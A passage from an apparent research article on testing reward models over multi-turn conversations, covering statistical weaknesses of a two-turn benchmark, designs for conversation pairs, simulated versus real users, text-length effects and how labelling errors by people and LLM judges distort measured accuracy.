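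The Anthropic data could also make things worse because workers continued each conversation from the reply they preferred, so the histories mostly contain replies that somebody liked. A reward model trained on these histories gets few examples of conversations that continue after a bad answer, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat's 256 attempts at a mathematics question probably include many.

#### The oracle

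The available evidence doesn't suggest that GPT-4's own grading was worse on conversations. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with the votes of human experts, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on first turns and 84% on second turns. Two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time on first turns and 82% on second turns.

Those comparisons were easier than the ones in the two-turn test. They involved six chatbots of very different quality, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, and agreement fell to about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched. Ranking 256 conversations by a single chatbot is likely to be at least as hard as comparing two closely matched chatbots.

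Misjudging answers is a particular risk in mathematics. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer to compare against, it did so in 3 of 20. Chen and colleagues supplied reference answers for both turns, which should have removed most of these errors. But they asked for only a number, without written reasoning, and averaging ten such numbers does not correct a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time.

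### Twenty prompts

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If scores vary equally from prompt to prompt in both tests, the standard error with 20 prompts is √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as large as with 100.

Suppose a reward model's RETA has a standard deviation of 0.1 across individual prompts. The standard error is then 0.010 with 100 prompts and 0.022 with 20. A model with a true RETA of 1.032 would score below 1.0 in less than 0.1% of tests with 100 prompts, but in about 8% of tests with 20.

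Assuming equal spread probably understates the spread on MT-Bench. Grades for ordinary advice tend to bunch together, while an answer to a mathematics question is often either right or wrong. Suppose a quarter of the conversations about a mathematics problem earn a 9 and the rest earn a 2, for an average of 3.75. A reward model whose top quarter contains only correct conversations has a RETA of 9 / 3.75 = 2.4 on that problem, while one whose top quarter contains only wrong ones gets 2 / 3.75 = 0.53. On the helpfulness prompts, even perfect selection averaged only 1.184. If the standard deviation on MT-Bench were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the model above would have a 24% chance of scoring below 1.0.

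One such problem can decide the result when there are few prompts. A reward model that scores 1.02 on 19 prompts and 0.6 on the twentieth averages 0.999, which looks like guessing. With 99 prompts at 1.02 and one at 0.6, it would average 1.016.

The 256 conversations per prompt can't make up for the 60 question sets that Chen and colleagues left out. At the same price per conversation, labelling all 80 sets would have cost about $256 and halved the standard error.

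If several reward models are at the baseline, some should also score below 1.0 by chance, since a model with a true RETA of exactly 1.0 will do so about half the time. Chen and colleagues draw standard errors around their curves, but they report no test of whether any model was reliably below the baseline. A simple test would be to count the prompts on which each model scored below 1.0. A model that guessed at random would score below 1.0 on 15 or more of 20 prompts about 2% of the time. Among ten such models guessing independently, the chance that at least one would reach that count is about 19%, so a tester who picked out the worst of ten would need to interpret even that result with care.

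Comparisons between reward models are somewhat more reliable than comparisons with the baseline, because all ten models scored the same conversations and an unusual prompt may affect them all similarly. So Starling-7B's lead over the weakest models is more believable than the claim that the weakest models are worse than random.

### If some scores really are below 1.0

Even if some of the reward models do have a true RETA below 1.0, the difference can be too small for most users to notice. At η = 1/4, a RETA of 0.98 means that the quarter of conversations a model ranks highest have grades averaging 2% below the overall average. If the overall average is 6.5, those conversations average about 6.37.

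If the true score were below the baseline, some feature that is more common in the worse conversations would have to be causing it. Chen and colleagues don't investigate which feature, but there are at least three candidates.

A reward model that favors long replies could do well on requests for advice, where more detail is often welcome, and badly when the user wants an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, as in one of the MT-Bench follow-ups. Zheng and colleagues showed how strong this preference can be in LLM judges. They took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. If a scalar reward model had the same bias as GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, its disagreements with a GPT-4 oracle would consistently favor the longer reply.

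Length can also affect reward models that have no preference for long replies, because errors are harder to find in a longer text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on long replies and found that their performance was related to both the length of the reply and the position of the error in it. The pattern differed between reward models that work as classifiers and generative ones. The test used single long replies, so we can only guess whether the same holds for two shorter replies in a conversation.

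Another possible explanation is truncated input. Chen and colleagues trained RMv1 on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and their other single networks on up to 2,048. In the user-shared ChatGPT conversations that Zheng and colleagues collected, replies averaged 373 tokens. Two average replies plus the questions would fit within either limit, but two long replies could easily exceed 1,024 tokens. If the software then dropped the end of the text, RMv1's scores would leave out some of the reply that the oracle emphasised. Chen and colleagues don't report how long their conversations were or what happened to those over the limit. RMv1 and RMv2 had the same batch size and similar learning rates, so a large gap between them on the longest conversations would point to truncation.

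The last candidate is unfamiliar subjects. Bai and colleagues give an example of their reward models failing on text unlike the training data, which was all written by language models. Anthropic researchers wrote two replies to a user who asks how a US presidential election works. In one, the assistant admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a detailed and confident account with wrong figures. The reward models scored the second much higher. Favoring confident detail would be harmful on mathematics and coding questions that the reference policy often gets wrong. Small chatbots of the time did poorly on these questions. In Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, Vicuna-13B won 47% of the time on science questions but only 18% on mathematics.

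A tester with the original data could check these explanations without collecting new grades. They could correlate each reward model's scores with conversation length within a question set, count the conversations over the limit, and calculate RETA separately for each category. The category results would be only weak evidence, because each category has just two or three question sets on average.

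### A result about ten small models

All ten reward models had 7 billion parameters or fewer per network, and they judged conversations by one small chatbot. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on these models' helpfulness scores when picking one to compare whole conversations on other subjects. Ziya-7B would have looked like a poor choice by its helpfulness score, but it was one of the best on MT-Bench, where several models with better helpfulness scores did worse.

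The comparison is much weaker evidence that a second turn makes reward models fail. The new subjects, the varying first replies and the small number of prompts could explain the drop between single replies and two-turn conversations. Bai and colleagues also found only a slight loss of accuracy after the first exchange. The claim that some models do worse than random is weaker still, because it is based on 20 prompts and on curves with no reported test against the random baseline.

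## Building conversation pairs that isolate the effect of earlier turns

To test whether earlier turns make a reward model less reliable, a tester has to change those turns and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues changed the subject, the number of prompts and the number of varying replies all at once, so their results can't separate the causes. A tester can avoid many of these problems by choosing the right kind of pair.

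In the table below, u is a user message and a is the assistant's reply to it. In the second conversation, b is a different reply, and v is a user message that differs because the user was responding to b.

| Design | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final-reply pair | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3 | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 b3 |
| Fixed user messages | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3 | u1 b1 u2 b2 u3 b3 |
| Free conversation | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3 | u1 b1 v2 b2 v3 b3 |

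Fixed user messages and free conversations both produce whole-conversation pairs. They differ in whether the user can react to what the assistant wrote.

### Final-reply pairs

In the nut-allergy example, the two conversations are identical until the final reply. One ends with the detailed recipe for almond cake and the other with the two-line recipe for lemon sorbet. The sorbet recipe is better only because the user mentioned a nut allergy two turns earlier.

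Pairs like this can reveal any fault in the last reply that involves the history, such as a forgotten instruction or a contradiction. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of the models that write replies, includes an example of a contradiction. An assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and tells the user to register it after connecting to wifi. Later the user says the wifi works and asks whether choosing a book is all that's left to do. Most leading models of the time said yes. A final-reply pair could compare that answer with one that reminds the user to register. This design can't reveal a fault in an earlier reply, because both conversations contain the same earlier replies.

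Final-reply pairs are the easiest to make. The tester can take histories from existing conversations, and 16 replies to one history give 120 pairs. These pairs also suit scalar reward models, because the part of the score that depends only on the history cancels when the two scores are subtracted. Li and colleagues point out that existing preference sets often contain such pairs.

A high score can still mislead, because a reward model may not need the history to get the pairs right. Suppose the better reply in 80% of pairs would also be the better answer to the last message alone. A reward model that did not use the history could then score 80%. The tester can check for this by deleting the history and scoring the pairs again.

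A stricter check adds a second version of each history that changes which response is better. Without the allergy, the detailed cake recipe is better than two lines on sorbet. A reward model that ignores the history ranks the two responses the same way both times, so it gets one version right and scores 50%.

Borrowed histories cause a different problem, because their quality can affect the replies that follow. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) rewrote the character's side of five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns, once to make it better and once to make it worse. They kept the user's messages and the plot the same. Four language models then continued the conversations. On a five-point scale, their replies scored about 0.21 higher after the better histories than after the originals, and about 0.13 lower after the worse ones.

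The effect can be much larger when the last request depends on what came before. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and the assistant's last reply has to account for them. In cases where one model had passed and another had failed, they gave the failing model the passing model's entire history, and it then passed 62.5% of the time. When they did the reverse, the model that had passed now failed 60.4% of the time. When they gave models their own histories again, no verdict changed.

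Both experiments tested models that write replies, but reward model tests are built from such replies. If a tester takes every history from one strong model, few of the collected replies will follow a mistake, so the test can't show how the reward model scores attempts to correct one.

### Fixed user messages

In this design, the user's turns are scripted, as in MT-Bench, and every reply can vary. It can reveal faults in earlier replies and conflicts between replies, such as three courses that all need the oven at once. It needs no live user, but the oracle has to read whole conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on multi-turn conversations, classifies most MT-Bench-style tests as static because the script exists before the conversation starts.

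A scripted message may not fit the reply before it. Suppose the second message in the dinner script is "Can I make the soup the day before?" That works if the assistant suggested tomato soup, but not if it suggested bruschetta. An assistant that suggested bruschetta and then explains how to store soup is inconsistent with its earlier reply, and one that points out the mismatch may look confused even though the script caused it. If the oracle marks either response down, the label depends partly on whether the assistant's first suggestion happened to match the script.

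Replaying the user messages from one assistant's conversation makes that assistant's outcome more likely. Chen, Li and colleagues gave a model only the user messages from another model's conversation. When the other model had passed, 45.8% of the tested model's failures became passes, and when it had failed, 54.2% of the tested model's passes became failures. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict only 3.6% of the time.

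This problem is older than today's chatbots. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) compared dialogue systems for tasks such as making bookings. A model called MTTOD came first when the test used recorded user messages, which produced incoherent dialogues, but UBAR came first when a simulated user made the dialogues more coherent. The leading models were close in both tests.

One remedy is to script follow-ups that fit any sensible reply. For example, one MT-Bench follow-up is to rewrite a blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A, which works whatever the post was about. *One Battle After Another* (2025) notes that writing such scripts takes a lot of human work, and that developers may tune their models to a fixed set over time. A tester who uses a script should read a sample of the conversations and report how often a scripted message didn't fit.

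### How quickly the possibilities multiply

If there are 16 possible replies at each turn, three turns give 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 conversations, which make about 8.4 million pairs. Only 0.37% of those pairs differ in the final reply alone, while about 94% already differ in the first reply. So when a reward model gets a random pair wrong, the tester can't easily tell which turn caused the error.

That count assumes the user's messages are scripted. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that the number of possible conversations also depends on what the user does. If the user could respond in four ways to each of the first two replies, there would be 65,536 possible conversations.

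Labeling all 4,096 conversations would be expensive. At the 1.25 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4's grades, this would cost about $51 for a single set of questions, and three-turn conversations take more tokens to grade.

A branching sample gives more information for about the same amount of labeling. Instead of generating 256 separate conversations per question set, as in the two-turn test, a tester could generate 16 first replies and then 16 second replies after each. Conversations that share a first reply differ only in the last reply, so accuracy within each group of 16 shows how well the reward model judges the last reply. Comparing the 16 groups' average scores shows whether the model also gives higher scores to conversations that began well.

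This makes the comparison between groups less precise, because the test now covers only 16 first replies per question set. With three turns, four replies at each turn would give 64 conversations, which is feasible but leaves only four first replies.

### Live and simulated users

In a free conversation, the user reacts to each reply, so an assistant that asks about allergies before suggesting anything will get different messages than one that starts with a recipe. Only this design can show how an assistant handles a complaint about its own work, or whether a question it asks early prevents problems later.

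Collecting conversations with people is expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations in which people got help with a math problem or a piece of writing. That is about $11 per conversation, nearly 900 times the price of one GPT-4 grade in the two-turn test.

People also differ from each other. Dou and colleagues examined 34 cases in which two people took the same mathematics problem to the same assistant. The two people's ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 56% of these cases, and only one of them reached the right answer in 35%. If the two sides of a pair come from different users, much of the difference in quality may come from the users.

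The user's messages can also reveal which reply the user preferred. Zhu and colleagues had an LLM judge grade replies that a person had already rated, then checked how often the grades put two replies in the same order as the person's ratings, where chance was 50%. With instructions fitted to that person's tastes, the judge agreed with the person 55.1% of the time when it saw the conversation up to the reply, and 61.3% when it also saw the person's next message.

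A user who writes "perfect, thanks" has in effect labelled the previous reply as good, and a reward model could score the conversation from that message alone. To check for this, the tester can blank out the assistant's replies and score the conversations again. If accuracy stays well above 50%, the user's messages reveal which conversation is better.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user's part. According to Dou and colleagues, it costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation, but it doesn't behave much like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service assistant. By an automatic check, the assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. When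 GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when it compared simulated users with those in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the averages for six simulators that relied on prompting alone ranged from 309 to 2,102. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback. Simulated conversations will therefore include few in which the user is curt, vague or annoyed, so they can't show whether a reward model scores those correctly.

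This bias can favour one assistant over another. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that only 19% of 13,530 real sessions opened with a user who was both clear and right about the cause of the problem. Three of four agents scored higher with a simulated user who was always clear and right than with a more realistic one, and the fourth scored lower. GPT-6 Astra gained the most, rising from 0.580 to 0.656.

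More detail about real users can make simulated conversations a better guide to real ones. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of a particular person's knowledge and writing style, the correlation between ratings of assistants in simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

General advice about how people behave worked less well. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues put their findings about real customers into a prompt for GPT-5-mini, and its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

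### Scoring each reply or the whole conversation

In a final-reply pair, only one reply on each side needs a score. With whole-conversation pairs, the tester can have the oracle grade every reply and take the average, or grade the conversation once. If qₜ is the grade for the reply in turn t, the average over T turns is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T) / T.

Averaging the scores of individual replies can hide a serious mistake. In a ten-turn conversation, nine replies might each earn a 9 and one might earn a 1 for suggesting an almond cake that could put a guest in hospital. That conversation averages 8.2, which is higher than a conversation in which every reply earns an 8.

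Averaging per-turn scores can also penalise good planning. Suppose one assistant first asks about allergies and diets, which earns a 5 because the user still has no menu, and then gives a menu that suits everyone, which earns a 9. Another gives a menu at once, then revises it after hearing about a nut allergy and again after hearing about a vegetarian, earning an 8 each time. The first conversation averages 7 and the second averages 8, but most users would probably prefer the first.

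The two methods also disagree on real conversations. Zhu and colleagues had simulated users talk to 16 role-playing models, and GPT-5.5 graded both a sample of replies and the complete conversations. GPT-5.4 scored highest on replies, with 4.73 out of 5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on complete conversations, with 4.32 to GPT-5.4's 4.18.

Those gaps are small, and Zhu and colleagues warn that close results depend on the choice of judge, as do whole-conversation grades in general. The gap is wider further down their ranking, where Qwen3-Max scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on replies (4.28 to 4.20) but much lower on conversations (3.42 to 3.90).

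Averaging is even riskier when the scores come from a scalar reward model instead of the oracle, because training doesn't make the model's scores comparable between turns. The average may mostly reflect differences between histories.

The right method depends on how a developer will use the reward model. A developer who uses best-of-n sampling to choose the next reply needs accurate scores for replies with the same history. One who trains on complete conversations needs an accurate score for the whole conversation. A tester who can afford it should collect labels for both single replies and whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human judgements of single turns and of entire conversations.

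### Length

More turns usually mean more text, and a reward model may have trouble with long text whether or not it is a conversation. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench to test this. Each of its 1,900 items has a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more replies to judge. The tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising and debugging code. To get replies of different quality, they sometimes removed the relevant passages or added distracting ones before a model wrote its reply.

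A first experiment tested four LLM judges, two with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. The judges compared pairs of replies on two tasks, questions about a single document and artificial reasoning problems, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. On the document questions, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B got nearly 100% right when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below 50%.

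Formatting errors may explain part of such a steep drop. Tang and colleagues found that the judges often failed to answer in the required format when the input was long, and a test like this counts an unusable answer as wrong. That probably explains why some models in their wider results scored 0% at the greatest lengths, although random guessing would score 50%. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a judge preferred the worse replies.

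The results across all seven tasks are also less dramatic. Before any extra training, nine of 12 models scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the four judges that fell below 50% in the first experiment, scored 74.9%.

Some models even did better on longer texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.9% at 4,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000. The mix of tasks, which also changes with length, may be the reason. Questions about a single document make up 4% of the benchmark's items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000.

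These are long documents, not dialogues. Zheng and colleagues found an average of 373 tokens per reply, so a conversation would take about ten turns to reach 4,000 tokens, and two turns would normally stay under 1,000. The drop at 4,000 tokens is therefore unlikely to explain poor results on two-turn conversations, but a test with ten turns would have to allow for it. The drop may also affect scalar reward models less. Tang and colleagues tested two strong ones and report that their accuracy was already high before training on long texts.

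### Matching conversations with single prompts

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compares one turn with several while keeping the subject the same. It takes requests from AlpacaEval, a test made up of single prompts, and adds related exchanges before them, for up to eight user messages in total. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies. The longest conversations are about 4,700 tokens, a limit meant to keep problems with long text from affecting the results. Each user message makes sense by itself, so the last request is the same with or without the earlier turns.

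The model under test writes only the final reply, and GPT-4.1 compares it with a reply to the same request without the conversation. In one version of the test, GPT-4 wrote this single-turn reply. In the other, called "Self", the model under test wrote it, so a score below 50% means that the model usually does worse after a conversation than without one. Nine of ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5 Chat at 40.2% and GPT-5.2 at 47.6%. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%.

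This tests the models that write replies, so it doesn't show whether reward models have the same weakness. But a tester can use the same matching on a reward model by giving it the same request and pair of replies twice, once without the related exchanges and once after them. If the exchanges don't affect which reply is better, any fall in accuracy comes from the added history.

Graf and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the quality of the earlier replies. They replaced GPT-4's replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of a small model, Olmo 3 7B. No score moved by more than 2 points. They conclude that the rankings hold. This is nearly right, but the top two versions swapped places on the "Self" test.

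This effect is much smaller than the one in *TurnFlow*, where another model's history reversed more than 60% of verdicts. The likely reason is that the last request in *TURNWISE* never depends on the earlier replies, whereas the final reply in *TurnFlow* has to fit everything the user has revealed. Also, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were weaker but not deliberately bad. The check is therefore good evidence that ordinary differences in quality do little harm when the history is background, but it doesn't cover histories that contain a mistake the last reply should correct.

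### A matched two-by-two test

To separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of length, a tester needs a short and a long version of every item in both single-turn and multi-turn form. The last request and the two candidate replies stay the same in all four versions.

For the dinner, the short one-turn version is a single message that mentions the six guests, the allergy, the soup and the squash, then asks for a dessert that will keep overnight. The long one-turn version adds several pages of recipes that the user pasted in. The short conversation spreads the same facts over three turns, with one-line replies from the assistant. In the long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies contain those recipes. The candidates are the almond cake and the lemon sorbet in all four versions.

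Chen, Li and colleagues used a similar method on models that write replies. They put all the user's facts and constraints, along with the last request, into one prompt. Models then consistently passed many requests they had consistently failed in conversation, and they still passed most of those they had passed before.

Suppose a tester prepares 200 such items and a reward model gets these accuracies. The numbers are invented.

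| | Short (about 300 tokens) | Long (about 4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 85% | 74% |
| Several turns | 82% | 66% |

A comparison of short single messages with long conversations would show a 19-point drop in accuracy, which combines the effects of length and turns. Lengthening a single message lowers accuracy by 11 points. Splitting the long message into turns lowers it by another 8, while splitting a short one lowers it by only 3. Turns may therefore do more harm in long texts, but the difference between 8 and 3 points is hard to measure with 200 items.

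Using the same items in every cell makes the comparison more precise, provided the tester compares results item by item. With separate sets of 200 items, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.6 points and could easily be due to chance. With matched items, the tester can count the items on which the reward model's choice changed. Suppose 26 went from right to wrong when the long text became a conversation, and 10 went from wrong to right. The difference is still 8 points, but its standard error falls to about 2.9 points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

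The added recipes must not change which dessert is better, so the oracle should label the pair again in each version. The allergy should also appear at about the same distance from the end in both long versions. Otherwise, an effect of the allergy's position could look like an effect of the turns.

All four versions use final-reply pairs, so the test can't show whether a reward model detects a bad earlier reply. Testing that requires a branching sample with several first replies. A reward model that does well on the two-by-two test might still rank the branches incorrectly. That would mean it can use a history to judge the next reply but has trouble comparing conversations with different histories.

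## Getting labels that hold up over several turns

Errors in a test's labels limit how reliable the test can show a reward model to be. In the matched tests described above, an oracle decides whether the almond cake or the lemon sorbet is the better dessert. If the oracle wrongly chooses the cake, the test marks a reward model wrong for correctly choosing the sorbet.

### How wrong labels change a score

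Let a be the reward model's true accuracy on pairs, and e the share of pairs with a wrong label. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a reward model's true accuracy, a, is 80%, it scores 74% when 10% of the labels are wrong and 62% when 30% are wrong. With 30% wrong, even a perfect reward model would score only 70%.

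The observed accuracy also equals 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e). Wrong labels shrink the reward model's advantage over chance, but they can't make it score below chance unless more than half of the labels are wrong. Poor labels could therefore explain why a reward model scores close to the random baseline on conversations, but they are much less likely to explain a score well below it.

Wrong labels can make a reward model's accuracy appear to differ between single replies and conversations when it doesn't. If a model is right 80% of the time on both, but 10% of the labels are wrong for single replies and 20% for conversations, it will score 74% on single replies and 68% on conversations.

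The formula assumes that the reward model and the oracle make unrelated mistakes. If both are right 80% of the time, this means they agree on 68% of pairs. But if they get exactly the same pairs wrong, perhaps because both favour long replies, they agree on 100%, and if they never get the same pair wrong, they agree on 60%. A high score can therefore mean that the reward model shares the oracle's bias.

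A tester can estimate e by having two people label the same pairs. If each is wrong at the same rate, independently of the other, the share A on which they agree is (1 − e)² + e², which gives

1 − 2e = √(2A − 1).

By this estimate, labellers who agree on 83% of pairs are each wrong about 9% of the time, and labellers who agree on 58% are each wrong about 30% of the time. Both levels of agreement occur in the studies below. Taking a majority vote of three labellers cuts the error rate from 9% to about 2% in the first case, but only from 30% to 22% in the second.

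The estimate of e is too low when labellers share a bias. It also assumes that each pair has a right answer, which is doubtful when people want different things from a conversation.

### People

Researchers usually report kappa instead of raw agreement. If C is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

There is little evidence that extra turns by themselves make people disagree more. In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, experts agreed about as often on second turns as on first turns. Newer studies use longer conversations, but the labellers in each study answered a different question, so their kappas don't show the effect of adding turns.

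#### Tutoring

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, tested whether AI tutors undermine learning, for example by giving away answers. They built 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in which a student puts increasing pressure on the tutor over five to eight turns. People checked samples of both in three stages:

- Undergraduates judged whether each item was scientifically sound and sounded like a real student. Their kappa was 0.82.
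- Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether it fitted the type of harm it was supposed to provoke. Their kappa was 0.74.
- Online workers with science or engineering degrees reached 0.69.

Each figure combines single questions and conversations. Hazra and colleagues attribute the decline first to the move from factual questions to judgements about teaching, and then to the move from experts to non-experts.

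All three stages concerned the student's messages. To assess the tutors, two doctoral students labelled 900 single replies and 300 conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure, using written definitions of 48 kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76. People can evidently agree well about conversations of this length when they have detailed definitions.

#### Personal preferences

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied a question with no such definitions. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots about topics such as money, family and relationships. Afterwards, they reviewed every turn and compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a second attempt that took their stated preferences into account, and one they had written themselves.

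In a small pilot, three people read seven of these conversations and predicted which replies the participants had preferred. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time. On average, any two of them agreed on 58% of pairs, and their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. They did better on yes-or-no questions about what the participant had wanted a reply to do, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51.

One of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When asked again weeks later, this person repeated only 60% of their earlier choices. Most conversations in the set have five or six turns with three comparisons each, so the 60% probably comes from fewer than 20 choices and could be far from the true rate. Still, it suggests that some of the disagreement would remain even if the users themselves supplied every label.

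The labellers here were mostly guessing at someone else's taste, so low agreement doesn't mean they were careless. If the aim is a reward model for the general public, a tester can estimate what most people prefer by averaging over many of them, but that average may be a poor guide to what one particular user wanted.

*AttuneBench* also offers a rough check on whether labels get worse as a conversation goes on. Eleven language models answered questions about what the chatbot had done in each turn, such as whether it gave advice. Their answers matched the participants' 86.6% of the time in the first third of a conversation and 83.2% in the last third. The drop is small and could come from errors by the models or by the participants.

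#### Clinicians

The clearest evidence that the question affects agreement comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Nearly all of its multi-turn conversations have three turns. Three licensed clinicians checked final replies against criteria written for each conversation, such as whether the reply gives the number of a crisis line. Over 2,908 criteria, their kappa was 0.64, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time.

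The same clinicians also rated 492 individual replies from these conversations as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and said whether each was fit to send. Kappa for these ratings was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. Rein and colleagues withdrew the ratings and made no claims about how chatbots' replies change from turn to turn.

The clinicians and the conversations were the same in both tasks, so neither expertise nor the number of turns can explain the gap. The tasks differed in how specific they were. Clinicians only had to check whether a reply contained a crisis line's number, but to judge whether it was "safe", each had to decide how much an early reply should already have done.

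Kappa can also be near zero when clinicians agree about most replies, because it falls when one label is much more common than the other. Among the final-reply criteria, the chatbots met 45% of those about calming the user down. The clinicians agreed on 81% of these, and kappa was 0.61. The chatbots met only 5% of the criteria that asked them to say they were not a clinician. The clinicians agreed on 93% of these, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, so kappa was only 0.27. AC1, an agreement measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.92.

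The clinicians could have agreed about most of the individual replies and still had a kappa of 0.03 if nearly all the replies were safe. Whether or not that happened, the ratings wouldn't reliably separate better replies from worse ones. A tester would need clearer instructions if the clinicians really disagreed, or a more varied set of replies if too few were unsafe. The tester should therefore report raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

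#### What to tell the labellers

Rein and colleagues compared two rules for scoring a conversation. Their standard rule counts a criterion as met only if the final reply meets it, because the user is left with that reply. The other rule counts it if any reply meets it. On 41 multi-turn conversations, a panel of three LLM judges agreed more closely with the clinicians under the final-reply rule (kappa 0.81) than under the any-reply rule (0.61).

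Because the clinicians were told to grade the final reply, this comparison isn't evidence for the final-reply rule. As Rein and colleagues acknowledge, it only confirms that the LLM judges applied the same rule as the clinicians. Choosing between the rules would take labels that don't assume either one, and the most obvious source, the turn-by-turn ratings, had failed.

Switching rules changed 202 of 1,500 verdicts, 193 of them from failing to passing. In the dinner example, suppose the assistant warns about nuts in its first reply and then suggests almond cake in its third. A criterion requiring a warning about nuts would pass under one rule and fail under the other. The instructions therefore have to specify which rule applies before labelling starts.

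They also have to settle what counts as meeting a criterion. The clinicians agreed least about whether a reply recognised the user's distress, agreeing on 75% of criteria. Rein and colleagues suggest that some clinicians wanted the reply to name the problem, while others accepted a reply that acted on it. They tested two other explanations, subtle signs of distress and vague references to the user's words, and found that neither was to blame. "Takes the allergy into account" can also be read both ways. One labeller might require the assistant to mention nuts, and another might accept any dessert without them.

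Better instructions can improve agreement between labellers. A structured labelling protocol raised agreement by 5 to 10 points in InterMT, the dataset of mixed text-and-image conversations. By the formula above, raising agreement from 70% to 80% would cut each labeller's error rate from about 18% to 11%. A reward model with a true accuracy of 80% would then score 73% instead of 69%, even though neither the model nor the number of turns had changed.

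A reply can meet every specific criterion and still be poor. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores follow clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. A tester may have to choose between a narrow question that people answer consistently and a broad one that is closer to what users care about.

### A stronger model as the oracle

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth for their two-turn test, and most large tests now use a language model because it costs much less than human labellers. How well this works depends on the question, as it does with people.

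Language models can label conversations very well when the criteria are specific. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 language models and chose the one that agreed best with the clinicians. Its average kappa with an individual clinician was 0.73, higher than the 0.64 between clinicians. When they repeated the selection with some conversations held back, the chosen panel's kappa on those conversations was still 0.72 to 0.73.

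The panel decides by majority vote, which cancels out some of the individual judges' mistakes, while each clinician in the comparison judges alone. So the panel isn't necessarily more expert than the clinicians.

Personal preferences are much harder to predict. In *AttuneBench*, the best of eleven language models, Claude Opus 4.7, predicted 64.6% of participants' choices between replies. If it supplied the labels, a reward model that was right about those preferences 80% of the time would score only about 59%. Three of the models did worse than chance, and the lowest, Qwen 2.5 72B, got 45% right. With that model as the oracle, the same reward model would score 47% and appear to be worse than guessing. Companies have released stronger models since, but a tester would still have to check a model's predictions against the choices of the people concerned before using it as an oracle for preferences.

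#### Strictness and favouritism

Language models also differ in how strictly they judge. On the *DistressBench* panel, Llama 4 Maverick passed more replies than the average judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed fewer, and their pass rates were about 13 percentage points apart. Rein and colleagues then rescored everything with three new judges. The new panel scored 4.5 points lower on average but ranked the 25 chatbots in almost the same order.

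Such a change does little harm to pairwise accuracy, but it can alter RETA because RETA depends on where the oracle's scale starts. If a tester grades single replies with one oracle and conversations with another, some of the difference in RETA between the two may come from the oracles.

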